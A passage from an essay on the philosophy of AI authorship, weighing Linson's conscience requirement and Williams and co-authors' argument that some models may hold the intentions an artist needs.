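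So we can't infer identical intentions from identical works, as the two writers of the same birthday poem also showed. This is less of a problem for Dennett than it may appear, because he would not judge a maker by one work. Someone could expose the random robot by asking it for a variation on the tune. The hard case is a person and a machine that would behave alike in every situation. Linson would still ask whether the machine developed over time among people or was switched on this morning with invented memories, and whether it can have experiences, make judgements and reflect or only looks up its answers in a table.

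Linson requires more of a machine *artist*. He thinks an artwork must come from someone with a conscience, meaning a sense of how one ought to act, formed through experience. He also thinks a conscience depends on consciousness. Artists use their conscience even when they decide that a work is ready for the public. If a machine has no conscience, its works express its designers, who decided that the machine was ready, even if they can't foresee what it will make.

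That is plausible for AARON, which Harold Cohen built to make drawings, but harder to believe of a general chatbot. Its engineers released it to answer all kinds of requests, and it would be strange to interpret Wimble as an expression of their lives. If the model expresses nothing, then perhaps nobody expressed anything with that hook, unless Ana did by asking for it or choosing to show it. Linson's requirement also concerns what makes something an artist, so a machine could fail it and still have intentions about names and lines.

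### The argument about artificial artists

*Artificial Artists and their Intentions* (2026), by Williams and his co-authors, brings these questions back to authorship. The paper argues that some models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist needs, but its abstract on PhilPeople doesn't name them. Philosophers ask artists for intentions of several sorts, and the evidence for them is far from equal:

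- **To give the work certain features.** The couplet experiments provide the best evidence here, because a state for a particular word shaped the line that led up to it.
- **To convey something.** The drawing provides some evidence, if "Wimble" really refers to the hook. Frankish would say that the model is only making a move in the chat game, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye that it conveys nothing.
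- **To make art.** Anscomb doubts that AI systems can yet form intentions of the kind that artistic creativity requires. A model can certainly represent the task of writing a poem. But it could carry out that task without any aim concerning art, just as a person can write a verse for a greetings card because it is Tuesday's job.

The last step in the paper's argument seems to be the weakest. Williams and his co-authors conclude that a lack of intentions is unlikely to keep models from being authors. That such intentions *may* arise in *some* models is a reason to stop assuming that models lack them, but it gives little support to this conclusion. An author needs the required intentions together, in making one work, and the evidence for different kinds of intention might come from different models or tasks. When Williams compared model states with human intentions, he also found important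 differences, especially in commitment.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as an intention. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, denies that AI systems can be authors because they lack agency, responsibility and expression. Williams and his co-authors could accept this, since they allow that something other than a lack of intentions may prevent AI systems from being authors. *AI as artist* (2025) is harder to dismiss. It denies that current systems can be moral authors, meaning authors with moral rights in a work, because they lack "intentionality with values-based reasoning". A model that calls a hook Wimble and keeps using the name might have an intention in Bratman's sense without meeting that condition, because it need not have reasoned from anything it values.
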